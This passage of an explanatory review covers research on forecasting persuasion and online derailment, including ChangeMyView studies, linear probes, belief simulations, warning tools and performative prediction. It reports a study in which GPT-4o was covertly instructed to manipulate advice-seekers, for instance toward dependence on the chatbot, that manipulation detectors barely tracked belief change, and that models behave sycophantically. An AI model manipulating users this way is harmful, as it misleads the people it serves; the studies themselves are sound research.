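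Some agents also estimate what the other side wants. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), a model considers the six ways the other camper might rank food, water and firewood, and assigns a probability to each one after every turn. Researchers can check these probabilities against the camper's real priorities.

Knowing the other side's priorities may not lead to a better deal, though. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told AI negotiators what their counterparts valued. The agents represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals. They often made concessions on what the other side wanted without asking for enough in return, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

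## Forecasting whether someone will be persuaded

Dana's message that two other people are coming to see the bicycle on Saturday raises three separate questions. The first is whether it uses a known persuasion tactic, which it does, because it makes the bicycle seem scarce. The second is whether it is a better argument for buying than, say, a description of the new brakes. The third is how much it will persuade Lee.

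Software that answers one of these questions well may be poor at the others. Lee may recognize the tactic and find it annoying, or he may have decided to buy before Dana wrote anything. Only the last question is about what a particular person will end up believing.

### Picking the stronger argument

In 2016, Tan and colleagues matched each line of argument that earned a delta on ChangeMyView with an unsuccessful one that answered the same post in similar words. They trained simple statistical models to identify the successful argument in each pair from the challengers' opening replies, and tested them on 807 new pairs.

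A model that used only the reply's vocabulary picked correctly 59.6 percent of the time, and one that compared the reply's wording with the post's reached 65.1 percent. Successful replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the post, perhaps because they raised new points. Longer replies succeeded more often, so length alone did about as well as vocabulary, at roughly 60 percent.

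Forecasting persuasion is much easier when you know that exactly one of two replies succeeded. Tan and colleagues also tried to predict, from the original post alone, whether its writer would change their mind. The AUC was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In a pilot study, human readers shown two posts couldn't tell which writer was open to persuasion.

The paired task is also hard for language models. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) had five models, including OpenAI's o3, rate each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 10. The higher-rated reply won only 54 to 57 percent of the time, so counting words would have worked better. When the researchers instead showed a model both replies and asked which was more persuasive, it tended to choose the second, regardless of content. Accuracy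 improved when the models rated each reply separately for six strategies, such as distraction and attacks on reputation.

*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores. The researchers had language models rate each reply on eight qualities, including how interesting, shareable and truthful it seemed. They then converted the ratings into a predicted change of belief, using a formula fitted to an earlier experiment on real people's beliefs. A random forest trained on 3,456 pairs used the ratings and the predicted change to classify replies as successful or unsuccessful. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with the accuracy of the same language model when asked to pick the winner.

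| Language model | Asked directly | Ratings given to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64.9 | 73.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| Gemma2 9B | 56.9 | 82.3 |

The formula on its own scored between 54 and 64 percent, so what predicted belief change in the experiment transferred poorly to the forum. The classifier relied most on ratings of how influential, shareable, attention-grabbing and "interesting if true" a reply was. Ratings of truthfulness were among the least useful, which Hoang and colleagues suggest may be because replies on ChangeMyView don't vary much in accuracy.

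Part of the improvement must come from training, because the classifier learned from thousands of pairs with known winners, while the language models answered without any examples. The 82.3 percent figure also needs checking, because it comes from the smallest of the three models, which did worst when asked directly. Each model rated both replies of a pair in the same prompt. If the winner usually appeared in the same position, the bias that Labruna and colleagues found could make the ratings reveal it. A convincing replication would therefore rate each reply in a separate prompt.

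Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, showed models a post and a single reply and asked whether the reply would change the poster's view. Half of the replies had earned a delta. The task was a real forecast because the models saw nothing of the poster's reaction. GPT-5.5 was the best of the eight models but was right only 58.9 percent of the time. Its agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

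The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the task. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered as the poster, it classified about 80 percent of the replies as persuasive. When it predicted the poster's response as an outside observer, the figure fell to about 20 percent. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 54 percent as the poster and 53 percent as an observer. All eight models predicted persuasion less often as observers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, since a model answering as the poster is addressed directly and tends to agree.

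The models' forecasts were wrong partly because they weighted features of the replies differently from the posters. Posters more often gave deltas to replies that used new vocabulary, as Tan and colleagues had found, while the models gave higher probabilities to replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded the poster 41.7 percent of the time, but the models' average forecast was 24.3 percent. That comparison rests on only about 60 replies.

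### Tactics and changes of belief

A delta records that someone changed their mind, but not by how much. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the change directly in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain who asked it for everyday advice.

Each participant chose a question on a topic such as money, health or relationships, and rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For example, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more is generally beneficial, even at high risk. After five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, participants rated the same statement again.

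The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In four of them, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The incentive was harmful in two of these, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot, and prosocial in the other two, such as supporting the user's wellbeing. In the remaining two conditions, GPT-4o had no hidden incentive. Within each pair, GPT-4o used the participant's personal profile in one condition but not the other.

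Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movements in either direction. The median change was near zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points, so some people's ratings moved a lot while many barely changed. The odds of shifting toward the harmful belief were twice as high when GPT-4o had a harmful incentive. In a smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the adviser, the ratings of 115 participants moved by 15.8 points on average.

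Some of this movement is probably noise, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. This noise limits how accurate any prediction can be, though nobody knows by how much.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs. They had GPT-4o apply the methods' prompts to all 1,035 conversations, which produced nine scores. The best of these had a correlation of only 0.137 with the size of the belief change. The other eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

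Even the 0.137 correlation came from an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was, from 1 to 5, rather than from spotting tactics. The same method's check for unethical persuasion strategies had a correlation of −0.023. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still be good at identifying manipulative language, which their developers designed them to do. A platform might want to stop a chatbot from guilt-tripping its users whether or not the guilt-tripping persuades them.

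The correlations may be weak partly because some tactics backfire. In experiments reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants were less likely to move toward a model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. A detector that counts all of these tactics as manipulation combines effects that partly cancel out.

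On ChangeMyView, too, some tactics were associated with a higher chance of persuasion and others with a lower one. Freeborn and colleagues used a language model to label the strategies in each reply, then estimated how each strategy was related to the chance of a delta. In the model that predicted best, conceding a point had a coefficient of +0.86 and building empathy +0.39. Challenging the poster's assumptions had a coefficient of −0.37 and changing the subject −0.48. Appeals to logic and evidence had a slightly negative coefficient, −0.16.

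A challenger can more easily find common ground with a poster who is already wavering, and a stubborn poster may draw more direct attacks, so this doesn't show that challengers should concede more.

### Predicting how far a belief moves

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating. The models received the statement, the starting rating and the whole conversation. In a second test, they also received the participant's profile, which covered demographics, personality, moral values and life goals.

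The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual changes, followed by two measures of error in points on the 100-point scale. Both error measures are for forecasts made without profiles. The root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large misses. The last row shows what a forecaster would have scored by predicting that nobody's rating would change.

| Model | Correlation | Correlation with profile | Root-mean-square error | Average error |
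|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| No change | – | – | about 22 | 15.7 |

The correlations are well above chance, but the errors are large. GPT-4o's average error was only 1.4 points lower than the error from predicting no change. DeepSeek did about as well as predicting no change, and Llama and Gemini did slightly worse.

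These results are compatible because a correlation ignores whether the predicted changes were the right size. Llama's predictions, for instance, were 2.8 points too high on average. If a forecaster rescales its predictions as well as possible, its root-mean-square error is

σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the real changes and r is the correlation. With σ = 22.4, Llama's error would fall from 21.9 to about 20.2. GPT-4o's would stay at about 20, so rescaling has almost nothing left to offer it. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21 percent of the variance in how much people moved.

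Some of that 21 percent may come from the starting rating alone. A participant who starts at 95 can rise by only five points but can fall by 95, so a model could predict some of the changes without seeing the conversation. The manipulation detectors scored only the conversation, and the researchers compared the detectors' scores mainly with the size of the change, not its direction. The gap between 0.137 and 0.46 therefore overstates the advantage of asking a model to predict belief directly. A better baseline would predict the change from the starting rating alone.

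Profiles with details such as age, income and personality scores helped DeepSeek but made little difference to the other models. GPT-4o tended to underestimate people's final ratings, and profiles made this slightly worse. Such details may add little once a model has read what the person wrote about the question itself.

GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, when the adviser had a harmful incentive and used the participant's profile. For personalized advice with a prosocial incentive, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that beliefs are easier to predict when the persuasion is more obvious. But correlations also fall when people's belief changes vary less, even if the errors stay the same size. For three of the four models, error size didn't differ significantly between conditions.

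The most important limitation is that the models read the finished conversation, so they estimated a change that had already happened rather than forecasting one. If a participant wrote in their last message that the advice had convinced them, the model only had to detect this. Freeborn and colleagues' forecasts, which used only the earlier part of each discussion, did not beat the reference forecast.

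Cutting the PUPPET conversations after two or three exchanges would better show how much a model can predict in advance. Repeating the test with current models would also be worthwhile, since all four models tested date from 2024 or 2025. Because participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation, the data can't show whether anyone still held the new belief a week later.

### Reading the outcome from a model's internal activity

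Tracking persuasion during a conversation requires a new estimate after every message, and prompting a large model each time is slow and expensive. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, instead used linear probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

If h is the list of these numbers at some point in the conversation, the probe estimates the probability of persuasion as

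p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. If a chatbot is already processing the conversation, the probe adds almost no computation.

The researchers took h from a late layer of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They trained the probe on dialogues written by GPT-4o, about 100 in which the persuasion succeeded and 100 in which it failed. They tested it on the charity appeals in PersuasionForGood, which are conversations between real people, and on DailyPersuasion, in which AI agents play both parts.

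In the human conversations, which lasted about 20 turns, the probe best separated donors from non-donors at turns 8 to 12, when people usually said whether they would donate. It did worse during the opening small talk and after turn 12, when the participants discussed practical details and said goodbye. In one conversation that ended without a donation, the probability dropped sharply when the person said, "I just can't see doing that", then rose when the two wished each other a nice day.

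The AI agents usually held out until the last turn or two and then gave in. The probe did poorly through most of each conversation but separated the outcomes perfectly by the second-to-last turn.

In both collections, the probe mainly detected a decision after someone had expressed it. It can help researchers search thousands of transcripts for the moment when people agreed or refused, but it gives little advance warning. Prompting the same Llama model produced peaks at almost the same turns, so the timing seems to reflect the conversations more than the method.

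Separate personality probes came closer to forecasting. Jaipersaud and colleagues flagged people whose messages at turns 3 to 5 suggested very low agreeableness or high neuroticism. This identified a large share of those who wouldn't donate, with few false alarms, several turns before most people announced a decision. High agreeableness and low neuroticism were much less useful for finding donors.

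The researchers chose these traits after seeing the pattern in a few conversations from the same collections, so the result needs a test on new data. The probes may also have measured early reluctance to donate rather than a lasting personality trait. In one conversation, the agreeableness estimate fell sharply when the person asked a clarifying question.

The main test also has a problem, because a probe could gain accuracy by telling AI writing from human writing. The original collections had too few failed attempts at persuasion, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more, including some of the refusals to donate.

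### Tracing belief message by message

Unlike a donation, a belief can rise and fall several times during a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked human participants to rate their belief in a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid," from 0 to 100 before the conversation and after every message from an AI persuader. The persuader, GPT-5, argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise, usually over four turns.

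Participants moved significantly further in GPT-5's direction than a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This was true for both spoken and written conversations, and for personal decisions that participants had chosen themselves.

The traces fell into two groups. In one, 44 people moved by an average of 4 points. In the other, 40 people moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The average across both groups is about 23 points, and predicting that for everyone would have been roughly 20 points off for a typical member of either group. A forecaster would do better to estimate the probability that someone belongs to the group that moves more. But the method sorts people into groups even when they differ only by degree, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that overall movement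 largely determined the grouping.

Appeals to authority and credibility were associated with smaller changes of belief, both in 32 of these conversations and in 750 debates from an earlier study. Both findings are correlational, and the one from the 32 conversations only just reached statistical significance. Models tend to predict that such appeals will help persuade people, and in Chen and colleagues' study they overestimated how well replies containing them would do on ChangeMyView.

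Moore and colleagues note that asking for a rating after every message could encourage people to keep their answers stable, which would make them look harder to persuade than they are.

The researchers also built a simulated person whose beliefs change in a more human way. It uses a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one belief depends on others. Someone who thinks that short videos reduce attention spans, for example, is more likely to think that social media make people stupid. The networks covered 27 claims, averaging about 3.5 beliefs each.

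After each message from the persuader, the simulation goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate points. It estimates which beliefs each point bears on, in which direction, and how far it appeals to logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program raises or lowers those beliefs. The size of the change depends on how relevant the point is and on how susceptible this simulated person is to that kind of appeal.
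3. A language model writes the person's next reply to fit the updated beliefs.

GPT-5.4 then read transcripts with their belief ratings and scored how human they seemed, from 0 to 100. The simulated people with Bayesian networks scored 81, and real people scored 80. An ordinary language model playing a person scored about 65, and one that had the network described in its prompt but didn't use it to update beliefs scored 64. These scores are GPT-5.4's judgments, so they are weak evidence about how real people's beliefs change.

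A more direct test used 76 real people who had discussed one of the claims and rated several related beliefs before and afterwards. The researchers compared each person's results with those of a simulation that started from similar beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points with the Bayesian network, 14.5 with either of the other simulations, and 15.1 when they used another person with similar starting beliefs instead of a simulation. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal because the differences are small.

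Simulations predicted people better than other people did, which makes sense because one person is a noisy guide to another. Each has quirks the other lacks, so a simulation that always gave a typical response would have a lower average error, even though its responses would vary less than real people's. This test therefore measures how well a simulation predicts the average person, and is less informative about whether its behavior is realistic.

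The simulations differed much more when the persuader was a simple program that just repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false, without making an argument. The ordinary simulated person moved 7.6 points further in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the one with the Bayesian network moved 6.9 points less. In one case, repetition moved the ordinary simulated person by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one.

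The researchers didn't try the repeating program on real people, so we don't know how strongly people would respond to it, but it is hard to believe that repetition would beat GPT-5. The choice of simulation also changed which persuader looked best. Among six persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the repeating program came first with one of the ordinary simulations and second with the other, but last with the Bayesian network.

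## What happens when people see the forecast

In the tests described so far, the people talking never saw the forecast. Researchers have theorized a good deal about what happens when participants or moderators do see it, but the few tests in real conversations mostly measured how people reacted to a warning, not how the conversations ended.

### ConvoWizard

ConvoWizard, the browser extension for ChangeMyView, uses CRAFT, the 2019 model that updates its forecast after every comment. When a user clicks "reply", the extension estimates the risk that the discussion will turn uncivil. If the risk is above 0.55, it shows a message about tension on a red background, which is darker when the risk is higher. While the user types, the extension recalculates the risk every five seconds with the draft included. A second message turns red if the draft raises the risk, or green if the draft lowers it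 in a discussion that was already tense.

Chang and colleagues worded the messages to avoid blaming anyone or telling users what to post. They also turned away people with no history on the forum, because a troll could use the tool to find the most provocative reply.

In the first phase of the study, participants used the tool for 30 days, and 47 of them completed a survey. The second phase was a 60-day randomized experiment, which 14 people finished. For each post where a participant joined the discussion, the extension randomly turned its messages on or off. The researchers then matched replies written with the messages on to replies the same person wrote, at the same level of risk, with the messages off. This gave them 334 pairs.

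| | Tense, messages off | Tense, messages on | Calm, messages off | Calm, messages on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time (seconds) | 174.2 | 189.5 | 124.3 | 133.4 |
| Correlation between time spent and estimated risk | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Replies with formal language | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% |

In tense discussions, the estimated risk tended to rise as people wrote if they saw no warnings, and to fall if they did, though both correlations are close to zero. People who saw warnings also wrote more formally and asked more questions.

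Chang and colleagues expected warnings to increase drafting time only in tense discussions. They report that result because the 9 percent increase in tense discussions was statistically significant and the 7 percent increase in calm ones wasn't. But the two increases are too close to show that the effect was specific to tense discussions. The tests also treated each reply as a separate observation, although the same few people wrote them all.

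A bigger problem is that the researchers judged the edits by the same risk score that participants could see changing as they edited. One participant said, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." Another avoided words that seemed to set off the program, such as "you", whether or not the message was confrontational. Edits like these can lower CRAFT's estimate without making the reply any less annoying to its recipient. A better test would have readers rate the replies without knowing which ones had warnings.

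In the survey, 54 percent of participants said the warnings had kept them out of a fight, and the same share said the warnings had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. However, 62 percent said false alarms were a common problem, and 34 percent said the same of missed tension. This fits CRAFT's high false positive rate in Tran and colleagues' comparison. The participants had volunteered for a study of incivility, so they may have been unusually willing to heed the warnings.

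The study didn't measure whether fewer discussions derailed, and it was too small to do so. Suppose 10 percent of flagged discussions derail without a warning and 8 percent derail with one. A trial would need about 3,200 flagged discussions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Derailments could also fall because warnings keep people out of discussions, which would mean less debate as well as fewer fights. About 62 percent of participants said they were already less likely to join a discussion that seemed at risk. Chang and colleagues raise a similar concern, that such tools could discourage people from disagreeing at all.

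### Reminders on Nextdoor and Twitter

In May 2022, Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, announced a similar warning as a standard feature (Nextdoor, 2022). Its "Constructive Conversations Reminder" uses a model that reads the whole comment thread. If the thread seems likely to become heated, the reminder shows neighbors tips for a more empathetic discussion before they write a comment. Kim and colleagues cite the feature as a real-world use of conversation forecasting.

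The announcement says the reminder "reduces negative responses", but it doesn't mention a randomized trial or give a figure for the effect. Nextdoor (2023) reports that people edited or withheld 36 percent of posts after seeing its Kindness Reminder in 2022, but that feature reacts to offensive language in the user's own draft. Nextdoor also says the share of content reported as harmful fell by 35 percent that year. The company changed several features during the year, so nobody can tell how much the forecasts contributed.

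A large trial on Twitter shows how to interpret the 36 percent. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico randomly assigned 219,052 users to two groups for six weeks. When people in one group tried to send a reply that an algorithm classified as offensive, Twitter asked them to reconsider. They revised 22 percent of these replies and canceled 9 percent, but they sent only 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than the control group. One reason is that Twitter prompted people at most twice a day. On average, each user in the prompted group saw about two prompts and still sent 5.8 offensive replies. The share of drafts that people change after a warning can therefore be several times larger than the drop in offensive messages.

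In the trial, prompted users sent about as many replies overall as other users, so the prompts didn't seem to discourage them from replying. Their prompted tweets also received fewer offensive replies, which suggests that a warning to one person can change what others write.

But Twitter's prompts were much more accurate than any forecast of derailment. Before the trial, human raters judged 95 percent of a sample of flagged replies to be toxic, whereas perhaps one derailment alert in ten would be right on a forum where attacks are rare. Users also became more likely to send their replies unchanged with each prompt they saw. If people start ignoring prompts that are nearly always right, they will probably ignore alerts that are usually wrong even sooner.

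### Showing the forecast to moderators

A forum could instead show the forecast only to its moderators. Schluger and colleagues built a website that used CRAFT's risk estimates to rank live discussions on eight Wikipedia talk pages, including those about Donald Trump and global warming. Arrows showed whether the latest comment had raised or lowered the estimated risk. Nine Wikipedia administrators tried the site during interviews of about an hour.

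The administrators liked the idea of monitoring risky discussions, but there are too many for them to follow by hand. One compared the result to a hand grenade going off after they had walked down the street. Five of the nine said the scores and arrows would help them find discussions at risk. Several wanted to know how old each discussion was, because old ones are usually inactive.

Wikipedia's rules don't allow administrators to punish anyone before an offense, so they can respond to a forecast only informally. They might post a reminder to stay civil, or join the discussion and bring it back to the article. Some administrators said this often works, but another said it can backfire because editors assume that an administrator who turns up uninvited is preparing to sanction them.

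The interviews also revealed a problem with counting only attacks as bad outcomes. An administrator looking at one tense discussion with a high risk score expected the angry editor to "rage quit" instead of attacking anyone. If the editor did quit, the forecast of an attack would count as a false alarm even though Wikipedia had lost an editor.

The study shows that some administrators would use such a tool, but it had no control group and didn't measure outcomes, so it doesn't show that the tool would prevent attacks. Its results also suggest that a forecast's effect depends on who sees it. The same score could lead one moderator to post a friendly reminder and another to get into an argument about censorship.

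### Can a public forecast be right?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on an authoritative public forecast and change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the 1954 replies of Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections. Simon considered voters who join the side ahead in the forecast and voters who rally to the underdog. All three argued that a forecaster could allow for such reactions and announce a forecast that would still come true.

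Their argument uses a response function, f(p), which gives the probability of the outcome once forecast p has been announced. A public forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. This can be seen on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve for f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at least once.

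Suppose, for example, that a group of equally tense discussions responds to warnings according to

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p.

Without a warning, 60 percent of the discussions derail, the same share as with a forecast of 0. If the program forecasts a 60 percent risk, people become more careful and only 36 percent derail, so showing the forecast makes it inaccurate. The fixed point, where the forecast still matches the outcome after people see it, is 0.6/1.4, or about 42.9 percent.

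The argument requires f to be continuous, which it usually isn't when warnings have a threshold. Suppose a program shows the same warning only when its forecast is above 0.55, and the warning lowers the derailment rate from 0.6 to 0.36. Every forecast above 0.55 then leads to a rate of 0.36, and every other forecast leads to a rate of 0.6, so no forecast is correct.

### Retraining on the results

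Developers don't know the response function, so they can't solve for the fixed point. What they usually do is retrain the model on recent data. In the example with f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p, this happens to work:

| Round | Forecast shown | Share that derails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.456 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 0.418 | 0.433 |
| Eventually | 0.429 | 0.429 |

The original model learned from discussions without warnings, so it forecasts 0.6. After seeing that only 36 percent of the warned discussions derailed, the developers retrain it to forecast 0.36. This weaker warning prevents fewer derailments, so the next model forecasts a higher risk. The error shrinks with each retraining until the forecast settles at the fixed point.

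Perdomo and colleagues (2020) extended this idea from a single number to machine learning models in the paper that founded the field of performative prediction. If θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using it, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)),

its average error on the data it helps to produce. In ordinary machine learning, D would be the same for every model.

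A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model is not always optimal. In the example, the stable forecast of 0.429 has an expected Brier score of 0.2449, but a forecast of 0.444 has a better score, 0.2444. That forecast is slightly too high, since only 42.2 percent of discussions then derail, but it makes the outcome easier to predict.

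Developers can check stability by collecting new data and seeing whether retraining improves the model. Optimality is much harder to check because the data from one model don't show how people would respond to another. A better model may exist even when the current one is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges our beliefs.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

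ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. γ is the least the slope of the loss can change when the model's parameters change by one unit, and β is the most it can change when the data change by one unit. In each round, the distance from the stable model shrinks to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

For a single forecast p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, the squared error (p − y)² has a slope of 2(p − y), so γ and β are both 2 and the condition is ε < 1. In the example, raising the forecast by 0.1 lowers the derailment rate by 0.04, so ε is 0.4. The error therefore shrinks to 40 percent of its size each round, from 0.171 to 0.069 to 0.027. If people reacted more strongly, with f(p) = 1 − p, ε would be 1 and retraining could go on forever, because a forecast of 0.6 would produce a rate of 0.4 and a forecast of 0.4 would produce a rate of 0.6.

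In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than training on the latest round alone. With f(p) = 1 − p, for instance, the forecasts of a model that always trains on the last two rounds converge to 0.5.

The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* still gives the 2020 condition as the basic result and notes that standard retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. One assumption is that the loss is convex in the model's parameters. This isn't true of a neural network such as Gemma, so the guarantee doesn't cover conversation forecasters built on one.

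*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the assumption about how the data respond. Its method retrains on the entire history and chooses at random among the models from all the rounds. In the example with a threshold of 0.55, ordinary retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 0.6 and 0.36. Retraining on the entire history produces 0.6, 0.48, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.552, and the forecasts gradually settle around 0.55. About one in five of these models gives a forecast just above the threshold and causes a warning, so choosing among them at random leads to a derailment rate of about 0.55, which matches the forecasts.

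All of these results assume that a model has the same effect whenever someone uses it. Twitter's users paid less attention to each new prompt, so the response to a warning can weaken over time. If the response function in the first example weakened to f(p) = 0.6 − 0.1p, the fixed point would move from 0.429 to 0.545, so a model that was stable at first could be wrong within six months.

### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

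Retraining made the forecasts in the table more accurate, but it also made more discussions derail. The share that derailed rose from 36 percent with the first warning, which exaggerated the risk, to 43 percent with the final forecast, which was correct. With the threshold, about 55 percent derailed under the stable mixture of models, although warning everyone would have reduced this to 36 percent.

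Juan Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that remain accurate after people respond to them, however they respond. This is a stronger answer to Morgenstern than the one from 1954 because it doesn't require people's response to vary continuously with the forecast. But the paper also shows that such forecasts are often undesirable, since a forecast can be accurate and still lead to a bad outcome.

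The problem is clearest when a warning can be self-fulfilling. Suppose 20 percent of discussions derail when the announced risk is below 0.5, but higher forecasts make people so suspicious that 80 percent derail. A program that always announces 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always announces 0.8. Both have a Brier score of 0.16, but four times as many discussions derail under the second. If a developer starts with the second program, retraining will never correct it, because 80 percent of discussions will keep derailing, as forecast.

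Developers might choose whatever forecast leads to the fewest attacks. With f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p, they would always announce a risk of 100 percent, which would reduce the derailment rate to 20 percent. But that forecast would be knowingly false, and people would probably soon stop believing it. One ConvoWizard user complained, "It seemed to say everything was in danger of tension."

A more honest approach is to state the forecast's assumption. The program could show that 60 percent of discussions like this one derail when nobody gets a warning. That remains true after people read it, because it describes only discussions without a warning. If someone has measured the effect of warnings, the program could add that only 36 percent derail after one.

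### Measuring the effect

Measuring it is difficult if the program is already in use everywhere. Suppose a forum shows a forecast of 0.6 in every discussion of a certain kind, and 36 percent of them derail. Perhaps the warnings prevented many attacks, as in the example. Or perhaps the model overestimates the risk, and 36 percent would have derailed anyway. More data of the same kind can't settle this, because both explanations fit perfectly. They differ only in what would happen if the forum showed something else:

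| What people see | Share that derails if warnings work | Share that derails if warnings do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A forecast of 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| No forecast | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A deployed model usually gives the same forecast for the same text, so its logs contain no pairs of identical discussions with different forecasts. Researchers may therefore be unable to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of whatever in the text led to it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study this problem in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*.

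The simplest solution is to withhold the forecast from a random half of the discussions, as in the earlier comparison with sealed forecasts. Varying the forecast also shows how the response changes with the number. In the example, lowering the forecast from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the derailment rate by 0.12, which gives the slope of 0.4. But this means showing some people a number other than the actual forecast. A forum could avoid that by randomly varying the warning threshold instead.

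Ordinary logs can sometimes be enough to tell whether a forecast changes a discussion. The 2022 paper gives one favorable case, in which a program turns its estimates into a few distinct outputs, such as "warning" and "no warning". Discussions with estimated risks of 0.54 and 0.56 should be almost equally tense, but with a threshold of 0.55, only those at 0.56 get a warning. If the derailment rate drops suddenly at 0.55, the warning is the likely cause. This method requires many discussions close to the threshold, and it doesn't show what a warning would do in much calmer or angrier discussions.

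A trial on a real forum would also have to account for people influencing each other. If one person in an argument sees a warning and the other doesn't, the first may calm them both down. ConvoWizard randomly assigned each user to a group separately, which works for studying drafts. To study how discussions end, it would be better to assign whole discussions, so that everyone in a discussion is in the same group.

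How the trial counts attacks also matters, because ChangeMyView's labels depend on which comments moderators remove. Moderators who can see the forecasts will probably look more closely at the flagged discussions and remove comments they would otherwise have missed. The recorded number of attacks could then rise even if people became more polite. Raters who can't see the forecasts should therefore judge how discussions end in both groups.

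It would make sense to permanently withhold warnings from a random sample of discussions, perhaps 5 percent. Developers could then see whether the effect fades as people get used to the warnings. They could also train a model on this group alone, which would keep forecasting the 60 percent risk that discussions face without a warning. The drawback is that a warning might have prevented some of the fights in this group, though nobody will know whether warnings prevent any fights until someone runs the trial.

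### Performative power

A trial of one warning measures the effect of that warning, but users and regulators may also want to know how much a platform *could* change people's behavior if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) call this performative power. They define it as the largest average change that a platform could cause by choosing from a given set of actions:

power = max over actions a of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))].

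Here z(u) is a person's behavior or outcome under current conditions, z_a(u) is what it would be if the platform took action a, dist measures the difference between them, and E is the expected value. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that the concept could be useful in antitrust investigations, because a platform that can steer its users has a kind of power over them.

A platform's power over its discussions, measured by how much it can change the probability of derailment, depends on which actions it can take. Suppose a forum currently shows no forecasts, and 60% of its discussions derail. If it announced a probability of derailment p, the actual probability would be f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p. If the forum can announce any number, its power is 0.4, because announcing 1 would lower the probability from 0.6 to 0.2. If it can only announce forecasts that come true, its power is 0.171. If its warnings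 reach only one discussion in ten, both figures shrink to a tenth of that. A browser extension with a few dozen users therefore has very little power over a forum, even if it works well for them, whereas a pop-up built into the site could have much more.

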